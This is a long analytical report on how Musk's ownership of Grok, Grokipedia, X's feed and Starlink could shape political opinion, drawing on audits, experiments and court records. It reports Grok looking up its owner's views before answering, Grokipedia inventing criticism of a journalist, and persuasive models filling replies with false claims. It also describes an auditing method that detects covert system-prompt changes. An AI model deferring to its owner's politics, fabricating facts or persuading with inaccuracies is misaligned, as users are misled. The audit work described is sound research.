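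Others blamed different parts of the system. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the prompt changes seemed to have encouraged the toxic replies, and that models don't precisely understand their prompts. Musk blamed the training, writing on July 12 that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". All three explanations may be partly true. Musk's reveals the most about an owner's power, because he could write any prompt he liked and still couldn't get the political tone he wanted.

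### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

That same week, users of the new Grok 4 found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its search log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas before it answered "Israel". The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

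The behaviour was inconsistent. In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave him a long table of arguments from both sides.

Neither the system prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that the model searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had learned that it was built by xAI, which Musk owned. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It had added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and had promised to fix the model itself.

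Apparently nobody did anything to make Grok repeat Musk's opinions. Musk is famous and posts often, and Grok can search his posts. An owner who sincerely promised to leave a model alone could still end up with one that repeats his opinions, and would have to intervene to stop it.

### Whether Grok has moved towards Musk's politics

These incidents were short and don't show whether Grok's everyday answers have drifted. The *New York Times* tested that in 2025 with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* says the reporters recreated older versions of Grok by giving it the system prompts xAI had used at various dates. According to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by July 11, especially on government and the economy,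 and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. Of these episodes, this is the best evidence that Musk deliberately steered Grok's answers, because he announced the change before it happened.

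Even so, Grok's answers have continued to contradict him. In November, PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, complained that Grok was telling people to vote for Democrats. It had recommended every Democrat on a sample ballot from Virginia and backed a redistricting measure supported by California's Democratic governor. The evidence was screenshots from a few users, who may have shared them because the answers were surprising.

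A much larger test in October 2026 had the opposite result. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It asked each model three times per race, with web search on and an instruction not to hedge. 林's figures break down the 1,437 answers from each model as follows.

| Model | Democrat | Republican | Other candidate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
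| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,082 | 29 | 13 | 313 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86 | 952 | 24 | 375 |

When the models picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time. Grok's lean matches its owner's politics, but GPT leaned more strongly the other way, so a model can be lopsided without an owner like Musk. The result also depends heavily on the set-up. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question, so most voters who tried it there would have got no recommendation.

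The news sources Grok uses don't obviously explain its choices. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) asked five AI models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the 2026 midterms, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Grok relied most on the *New York Times*, a paper Musk is unlikely to have chosen for it. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when answering the same question on the same day, which helps anyone who checks one chatbot against another.

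### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Most chatbot replies reach one person, while an encyclopedia article stays online for others to read and quote. xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, as a rival to Wikipedia, which volunteers edit. It started with about 885,000 articles written by xAI's model, Grok, and now has more than six million. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok accepts or rejects them. By February 2026, Grok was also proposing most of the changes, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

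The journalist Charlie Savage found that Grokipedia's entry about him had his biography right but criticised him over articles that don't exist and events that never happened. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, thinks the software was trying hard to find criticism from a conservative point of view.

People who find such errors now have no way to get them corrected. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions in the three months before their August article, with about 13,000 suggestions waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found that none of the text had changed. The edit log had also become unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, even though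 some of those changes seem to have stayed in the articles.

### Party, ideology or owner

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes earlier research which found that both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently further right. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) examines three possible causes of this difference: favouritism towards Republicans, exaggeration of each politician's ideology, and Musk's political loyalties.

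The researchers started with people who have pages in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia. In February 2026 they matched 98,013 biographies across Wikipedia and Grokipedia, including those of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians. On November 8, five days after the midterms, they collected the politicians' biographies again and added 452 current officeholders and candidates, for a total of 1,614. The sample goes back to Andrew Jackson, and 959 of the politicians no longer held office. For 1,022 they also had a DW-NOMINATE score, which is independent of both encyclopedias because it uses votes in Congress to place members on a scale from liberal (about −1) to conservative (about 1).

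A classifier called Political DEBATE then read every sentence of at least five words. For each one it estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. Koch and Posztos defined two quantities:

lean = the average, over all sentences, of P(supports conservatives) − P(supports liberals)

lean shift = lean on Grokipedia − lean on Wikipedia

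A positive shift means Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author wrote it. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia opens its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

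Grokipedia changed the biographies of both Republicans and Democrats, but the average shift to the right was much larger for Republicans, which looks like party favouritism. In February, Grokipedia's version was further right for 89% of Republicans, with an average shift of 0.126, and for 53% of Democrats, with an average shift of 0.001. The results for the same people in November were almost identical, despite the March rewrite. The Democrats' average barely moved because Grokipedia raised both probabilities by about 0.04, which made their biographies more partisan in both directions, and the two changes cancelled out.

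The voting scores helped separate favouritism from exaggeration. If Grokipedia simply preferred Republicans, the shift should jump from one party to the other and stay fairly level within each. Instead it rose steadily with how conservatively a politician voted, inside both parties. Lean increased by 0.437 per unit of the score on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia. The ratio is 2.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.99 to 2.17. For a politician with score *x*, the average shift is roughly

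shift = 0.067 + 0.227*x*

A Republican at 0.5 therefore moves right by about 0.18, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so a moderately liberal Democrat hardly moves. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party. A politician in the middle of the scale also moves right, by 0.067, which complicates this conclusion a little, although a score of zero isn't necessarily politically neutral.

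The study used spending by America PAC, Musk's political fund, as a measure of his loyalties. In races where the fund had spent at least $100,000, 27 Republicans moved right by 0.172 on average. In similarly contested races without its money, 31 Republicans moved right by 0.156. The difference of 0.016 could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −0.039 to 0.072. This rules out a large bonus for the candidates Musk paid to support, but not a small one. The comparison also can't detect a slant in favour of all conservatives, which would serve his politics just as well. Grokipedia didn't edit articles about Musk-backed Republicans more often during the campaign either, but this is weaker evidence if the site had largely stopped updating in April.

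Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. An article that devotes more space to a senator's campaign against abortion may score as more conservative without endorsing the campaign. They also didn't test whether other companies' models would write the same way. Language models may tend to describe each politician as that politician's supporters would, regardless of who owns the model. Without that comparison, the stretching can't be attributed to Musk. Wikipedia is also an imperfect standard for comparison, since research cited by Vlahos and colleagues found bias in many of its articles on US politics.

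### Grokipedia in other companies' answers

When ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode searches the web, it may find a Grokipedia article and repeat the article's framing in its own words, under OpenAI's or Google's name. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a firm that studies web searches, that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. The count doesn't show how many of the answers were about politics or how closely they followed Grokipedia.

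This route carries Grokipedia's slant to people who have never used a SpaceX product. It also weakens the protection that separate owners provide, since two rival chatbots may agree only because both drew on the same Grokipedia article. Selling Grok wouldn't by itself prevent that. Outdated information can spread the same way. More than a month after SpaceX went public in June 2026, Grokipedia's article on the company still didn't mention the listing.

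### Detecting a hidden change

The May 2025 change to Grok's prompt was easy to spot, but a more careful change might not be. Kröger and Barkett tested a way to detect such changes from a model's answers alone. They adapted it from a test that other researchers had designed to detect stolen system prompts.

1. The auditor writes a few open questions about a sensitive topic and puts each to the model several times, to record how its answers normally vary.
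2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again.
3. Software turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the old and new answers separately, and measures how similar the two averages are.
4. The software then mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random and measures the similarity again, many times over. The *p*-value is the fraction of random splits that are at least as dissimilar as the real one. If it is below 0.05, the auditor treats the model as changed.

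Kröger and Barkett gave two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model prompts containing a religious outlook or belief in a conspiracy theory. In the conspiracy tests, they told the models not to reveal the belief and asked about general politics. The method correctly classified 95% to 100% of 100 comparisons in each experiment. For Grok 4, they wrote a version of its published prompt with a conservative Christian slant. The method classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with the slanted prompt and 13 with no change.

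Even typing errors in a prompt can set off the test, so a detected change isn't necessarily political. An auditor who checked 100 topics a day at this threshold would also get about five false alarms a day from a model that hadn't changed. The method can't find a slant that predates the first round of questions, and Kröger and Barkett didn't try it on fine-tuning, training data or retrieval. Auditors also have to test the product that people use, because Convovo got different behaviour from the API and the apps.

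*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) shows that frequent, large-scale checks of AI models are practical. Researchers queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using a survey of more than 12,000 questions.

### How far a chatbot can move opinions

A slanted answer matters only if it changes what somebody thinks. Two large studies from December 2025 show that chatbots can change people's views when set up to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. In the most persuasive set-up, a conversation shifted people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with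 GPT-4o remained a month later. Conversations also changed people's views more than written messages did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person, or using a larger model, mattered less. An owner controls both the training and the prompt. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their replies with facts and figures, and more of these were wrong. Fact-checkers might therefore catch a model trained to be highly persuasive, but a reader in the middle of a conversation probably wouldn't.

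In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points. The models persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it false, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

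People in these experiments had agreed to take part and read what the model wrote, and nobody interrupted to argue the other side. The researchers measured opinions on a scale, not votes. Someone who asks Grok about a senator may read only two sentences and then hear the opposite view at dinner, so a single slanted reply probably has much less effect than a conversation designed to persuade. But people may ask a chatbot hundreds of questions a year without suspecting that its answers favor one side, and neither experiment measured the effect of that.

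## The X feed: how an owner can steer what people see

A chatbot answers only when asked, but a social media feed shows people posts they never asked for. If the owner changes which posts come first, users have trouble noticing because they don't see what they missed.

### How X chooses posts

X has two main feeds. Following shows posts from accounts the user has chosen. For You, the default, adds posts from strangers and ranks everything together. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, traced how the code that X published in September 2025 fills the For You feed:

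1. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's interests.
2. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old.
3. A ranking model estimates how likely this user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it or react in some other way.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then adjusts the total, for example by cutting a stranger's post by a quarter.
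5. Further filters can remove posts marked as spam, gore or violence. The software puts the rest in order and adds advertisements.

As a formula, the score before adjustment is

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(repost) + …

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that is likely to annoy the user moves down.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the 2023 weight of a reply as 13.5. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of X's documentation which found that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, so a like was worth 0.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a careful explanation of a new tax and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For an insult about the same tax, both chances are 3%. If only likes and replies count, the explanation scores about 0.12 and the insult scores 0.42.

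| Weight of a reply | Explanation | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.118 | 0.420 |
| 5.0 | 0.075 | 0.165 |
| 1.0 | 0.055 | 0.045 |

The explanation comes first only if the weight of a reply is below 1.4. None of these numbers is about politics, yet changing one would change which post most people see. By August 2026, X had cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. Copying a post's link now counts 40 times as much as liking it, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). X is still changing what it rewards. In October, Musk said it was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

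### What Grok does in the ranking

In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender. X (2026) describes its ranking model, Phoenix, as a "Grok-based transformer" in documentation updated that May. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most chatbots. X also said it had removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, and most other rules of thumb.

Phoenix predicts a user's next reaction from that user's past likes, replies and shares. X adapted its design from Grok-1, an early version of Grok, but the chatbot itself doesn't read each post and decide whether people should see it. Rewriting the chatbot's system prompt wouldn't by itself change Phoenix's predictions.

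The 2025 code has another part that lets Grok influence which posts people see. When X switches it on, the software attaches 13 Grok-made annotations to every post, including labels for spam, gore, low quality and "slop". Four filters can remove posts based on these annotations, and the ranking model can use some of them as inputs. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of any of these labels in the code. If Grok labels one side's posts as low quality more often than the other's, those posts could lose readers even though nobody wrote a political rule.

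One label records whether a post leans left, right or neither. A comment in the code describes it as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published ranking system that acts on it. But the software can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it has shown each user. An owner with that log could see the political balance of each user's feed, which outsiders can only estimate.

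### What the published code leaves out

X's 2025 code release contains about 615,000 lines, some of which no longer do anything. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the code or data behind it. They found 13 places where working code depended on something X hadn't published, including the ranking models, Grok's prompts and the list that decides which "evergreen" posts get extra chances to appear. X set all 30 ranking weights to zero in the published files and supplied the real values separately.

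In 2023, X multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 version of the code. The ranking model still receives an author's subscription status, but the code doesn't show whether this raises or lowers a post's score. Bekavac and Mayer also found leftovers of 2023 filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. These show that X's engineers had built a way to favour the company's own business, but not how X used the filters.

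X has since filled some of the gaps. On August 13, 2026, it added the working weights and much of its filtering code to the rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't examine. In an interview quoted by Slashdot, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves. X also began to offer some users a page showing whether its systems had affected their account or posts.

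Publishing code doesn't prove that X runs the same code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to open the whole codebase and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the live system. Such a review would be more useful than another code release. But in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, Hutchinson (2026) points out that Musk didn't fully keep his earlier promises of openness.

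### Whether Musk boosted his own posts

In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had demanded changes because his post about the Super Bowl had drawn far fewer views than President Biden's. It said that about 80 people worked on the problem and that engineers multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Platformer relied on unnamed employees and internal messages.

Musk denied that his posts had received an abnormal boost and dismissed the source as a disgruntled employee. He attributed his low view counts to two technical faults. He said that one system had become overloaded whenever he posted and had failed to deliver up to 95% of his posts, and that the recommender had penalised large accounts for the total number of people who blocked them. Both faults are plausible, and fixing them would have raised his views without special treatment, but a multiplier of 1,000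 for one account would go far beyond fixing them.

When the company published its code that March, readers found labels that marked whether an author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used them only to measure the effects of changes, and it soon deleted them. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says earlier versions of the code revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The labels alone don't establish such a preference, because a company trying to avoid favouring anyone would also need to measure how its changes affected different authors.

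Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, looked for a later change from outside the company. They first used a statistical test to find when engagement with Musk's posts broke from its past average (Iyer, 2024, *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*). The test identified a break around July 13, 2024, the day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. They then compared the change in Musk's engagement after that date with the change for other prominent accounts. Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million more views than the others did, an increase of 138%. Graham puts the rise in reposts at 238% and in likes at 186%.

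The comparison controls for a general surge of interest in politics, but not for a surge of interest in Musk. He had endorsed a candidate on the day of an assassination attempt, which gave people who normally ignored him a reason to look at his posts. The recommender would then have spread those posts further, because it promotes posts that people are predicted to react to. A deliberate boost and an ordinary response to the news could therefore produce much the same graph.

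The evidence for a boost to Musk's political allies is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic collected 56,184 posts from popular Republican and Democratic accounts between January and October 2024. After mid-July, the Republican accounts gained about 952,000 more views, but reposts showed no significant difference between the parties. More views without more reposts could mean that the feed was pushing these posts to less interested people, or that Musk's larger audience came across accounts that shared his views. X had restricted researchers' access to its data, so some posts may be missing.

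A sudden change in the feed can also be an accident. In July 2026, X fixed a coding fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts that users didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). Someone who saw only the resulting numbers might have mistaken the fault for a new policy.

### What the feed does to people's opinions

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the feed's effect on real users without X's help (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). In summer 2023, they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay for about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either For You or Following, which at the time showed the newest posts first. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

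About a quarter of them had used the chronological feed before the study. The table compares the members of this group who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
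| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The switch moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the policy and current-events questions. That is a small change for one person but could matter across a large audience. The switch didn't measurably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Democrats' views hardly moved, so the average shift comes mainly from Republicans and independents.

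The mix of posts in each feed helps explain the result. Conservative posts made up about 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The share from news organisations changed much more, falling from about 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, where posts by political activists were more common. For public knowledge, the loss of news may matter more than the modest tilt to the right, because it leaves users with less reporting to check activists' claims against.

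People who moved the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no significant change in political opinion. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm came to follow accounts that would have put 60% more conservative posts in their chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off doesn't remove those accounts. The two groups may also have differed in personality or other ways that the surveys missed, since those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it.

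A later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar tilt around the 2024 US presidential election. It ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on X from November 5 to 28. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities, based on census data and surveys of political attitudes, and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. For You showed more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the Following feed did. It didn't significantly increase left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts. The audit couldn't test whether what X showed would have changed a person's mind.

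Either comparison may now be harder to repeat. In November 2025, X began ranking the Following feed by algorithm too, according to a news report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026).

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, November 2025) describes a third experiment, in which the researchers changed the ranking themselves. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension showed some people fewer of these posts and others more.

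People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared a shift of that size to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The experiment produced it without removing posts or needing X's agreement, which makes it an early demonstration of middleware, meaning feeds that users choose from third parties.

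### Engagement or the owner's politics

None of these experiments shows that Musk ordered a conservative tilt. Before he bought Twitter, the company's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, so at least part of the tilt is older than his ownership. Gauthier and colleagues also ran their experiment about a year before he endorsed Trump.

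Ranking by engagement could tilt the feed politically without any political instruction. In the Nature experiment, the average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. If conservative activists are better at provoking reactions, a recommender that ranks posts by reactions will show more of their posts. Wiedemann thinks Musk no longer has to tell programmers to favour his side, because the model has learned to promote posts that anger people, which keeps them on the platform.

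This doesn't clear the owner, who still chooses what to reward. An owner who knew that one party's supporters replied more often could help that party by giving replies more weight, and could truthfully say that the code contained no reference to politics. An owner could also notice an accidental bias and leave it in place because he liked it. Musk's intentions would be very hard to prove in either case, though readers would see the same posts whatever he intended.

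A narrower kind of deliberate slant should be easier to find. An auditor could run the ranker on pairs of posts that people react to equally often but that differ in politics or author. If the scores differed consistently, engagement alone wouldn't explain it. The August release may make part of this test possible. The test would detect a secret bonus for Musk's posts if the published system contained one, but not one that X had left out of the release.

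A company that owned only X could run the same recommender and get the same tilt. SpaceX's combined ownership adds to the risk only where the feed and the chatbot affect each other.

### When Grok learns from the posts it helps to rank

In June 2025, Musk asked X's users to reply to him with "divisive facts" for training Grok, which he described as politically incorrect but true. The people who replied were not a random sample of the public, because X's recommender helps decide who sees such a request and users choose whether to answer. A platform's owner can collect such material at almost no cost.

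The influence can also run the other way. Suppose Grok wrongly labels the first reports of a chemical leak as spam. The filter removes them from For You, so fewer people repeat them. Someone who has heard a rumour of the leak asks Grok, which searches X, finds little and replies that there are no credible reports. That reply is also a post, which other users may read and Grok may later find. A single mistake has affected the feed, the search results and the answer, yet the answer looks like independent confirmation that nothing happened.

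This is one way common ownership could raise *r*, the correlation between slants in the feed and in the chatbot. Nobody has shown that it happens often. The code published in 2025 can't show whether it does, because it includes neither Grok's prompts nor the labels Grok has given to particular posts. Phoenix is a less direct link, since it learns from users' behaviour and doesn't depend on how the chatbot rates a claim.

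X could also buy its labels from an unrelated developer, whose mistakes would be less likely to match Grok's. But Musk chooses the supplier, and he has little commercial reason to pay a rival for something his own company makes.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Users can tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, and the answer is public. This could help readers by showing them a false claim and its correction together. It could also make people more dependent on a single owner, who controls both the platform that shows the claim and the model that checks it.

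Grok's record is mixed. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts in which Grok discussed the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it, occasionally within the same minute.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied the practice on a larger scale in *@Grok Is This True?*. They collected about 1.7 million fact-check requests on X between February and September 2025, addressed to Grok or a bot run by the AI company Perplexity. When both bots judged the same post, they agreed a little more than half the time and strongly disagreed about one time in seven. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about 55% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 64% of the time.

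Grok therefore did somewhat worse than a second professional would have, on posts that were often hard to judge. Readers can also take a disagreement between the bots as a sign that an answer may be wrong, but only as long as X lets competing bots reply on its platform. In a survey experiment in the same study, the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, so Grok's reputation may limit both how much it can correct people's beliefs and how much it can mislead them.

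Community Notes are a more independent check. Volunteers write short corrections, and other volunteers rate them. A note doesn't appear just because most raters like it. The software estimates how much of each rating reflects shared political taste:

predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the average rating. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and its helpfulness stays low. Helpfulness rises when people who usually disagree like the same note, and X shows the note once its helpfulness passes about 0.4. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

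*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimates that after a note appeared, a post received about 46% fewer reposts than similar posts without one. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the spreading happened before the note appeared. Notes also need agreement across political lines, which is hardest to get on the most divisive claims.

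Musk can change Community Notes as well. In February 2025, he complained that governments and established media were manipulating the system and said he was working to fix it. Since that summer, X has let AI bots draft notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. If Grok wrote most of the drafts, the notes would be less useful as a check on Grok.

### What EU law has changed

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess how their recommendation systems affect elections and public debate, and reduce serious risks. They must also explain the main factors in their rankings, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data.

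The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for selling a blue checkmark that looked like proof of identity, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. The fine equals less than 2% of the revenue that SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, earned in the third quarter of 2026, so it alone is unlikely to change how X behaves.

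Bekavac and Mayer point out that the fine did not concern ranking. The Commission has been examining the recommender separately, and in January 2026 it extended that inquiry to X's move to Grok-based ranking. On the same day, it opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok itself, after the chatbot produced sexualised images of real people.

The required alternative feed may help less than its supporters hope. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the political views of people who had been using it. The option could do more for new users, who can choose it before the algorithm influences whom they follow.

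Access for researchers looks more promising. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for Grok's prompts and label definitions, a sample of the labels it has given to posts, and a record of which parts of the ranking system are switched on. Researchers would need the stored labels because Grok may label the same post differently on a second run. They could then test whether Grok marks one side's posts as spam more often than the other's, and whether those posts then lose readers.

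## Brazil, 2024: Starlink and the order to block X

In August 2024, a dispute between X and Brazil's Supreme Court over a handful of accounts drew in SpaceX's Starlink, which had played no part in it. X and SpaceX were still separate companies, but Musk controlled both. The episode shows how control of both a platform and a network can work in practice, including against the person who holds it.

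### From account orders to a nationwide block

On January 8, 2023, supporters of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro ransacked the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidential palace, calling for a coup. Justice Alexandre de Moraes leads two of the court's inquiries into online threats to democratic institutions and has ordered platforms to suspend many accounts, usually in confidential decisions. In April 2024, Musk said X would lift its restrictions on such accounts even if that cost the company its Brazilian revenue. Moraes responded by investigating Musk for obstruction of justice.

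The orders that led to the final clash concerned accounts that were harassing a federal police officer who worked on Moraes's investigations. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the accounts published photographs of the officer and the officer's family, and that one post was captioned "Wanted". Moraes (2024) gives the dates in *Voto*, the opinion he later sent to his fellow judges. On August 7 he gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, including a senator, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of delay. X didn't comply, and on August 16 he threatened to arrest the head of its Brazilian company. X closed its Brazilian office the next day, saying it had to protect its staff, but kept the service running in the country.

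Moraes concluded that X was leaving so that it could go on disobeying. On August 24 he ruled that the Brazilian companies behind X and Starlink belonged to one "de facto economic group" and had to pay each other's fines. The freeze on their bank accounts began on August 29, according to Congresso em Foco. Moraes had also given Musk 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil, and the deadline passed that evening without a reply. On August 30 he told Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, to have X blocked nationwide until the company obeyed the orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN) to get around the block faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day.

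Starlink told Anatel that it would not block X until the court released its frozen money, as Axios' *Starlink caught in crosshairs of Musk's feud with Brazil judge over X* (2024) reports. Anatel said no other provider had taken that position. On September 2, a panel of five justices unanimously upheld the ban. The next day, Starlink said it would comply but still called the freeze illegal.

On September 11 Moraes collected the fines by ordering the banks to transfer 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) to the government. About 7.3 million came from X and 11.1 million from Starlink, so the satellite company paid 60% of the fines for a dispute about posts on X. He unfroze both companies' bank accounts but kept the ban on X. X complied with the remaining orders, to suspend the user accounts and name a representative, on September 21, according to Brasil de Fato. It also owed 10 million reais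 because users had been able to reach it for two days during the ban, and 300,000 for having had no representative, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024). It first sent the money to the wrong bank. Moraes lifted the ban on October 8, after about 40 days.

The dispute was not fully settled, and in February 2025 the court fined X another $1.4 million for not handing over the registration details of a user whose account it had blocked. X said it could not supply them (JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Federal Court justice fines X $1.4M for non-compliance* (2025)).

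### How much leverage each side had

A government that wants to block a website depends on the companies that carry its traffic. One of those companies in Brazil, Starlink, had the same owner as X and did not block it for two days. Starlink had a little over 250,000 customers there. If each connection served four people, about a million Brazilians could have stayed on X, or 2.5% of the roughly 40 million who used it each month. That was far too few to rescue X's business in the country.

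Starlink's stated condition for blocking X concerned its own money. It didn't demand that the court restore X, so this is not a clear example of an owner using a network to help a platform, although refusing to block X would have had that effect.

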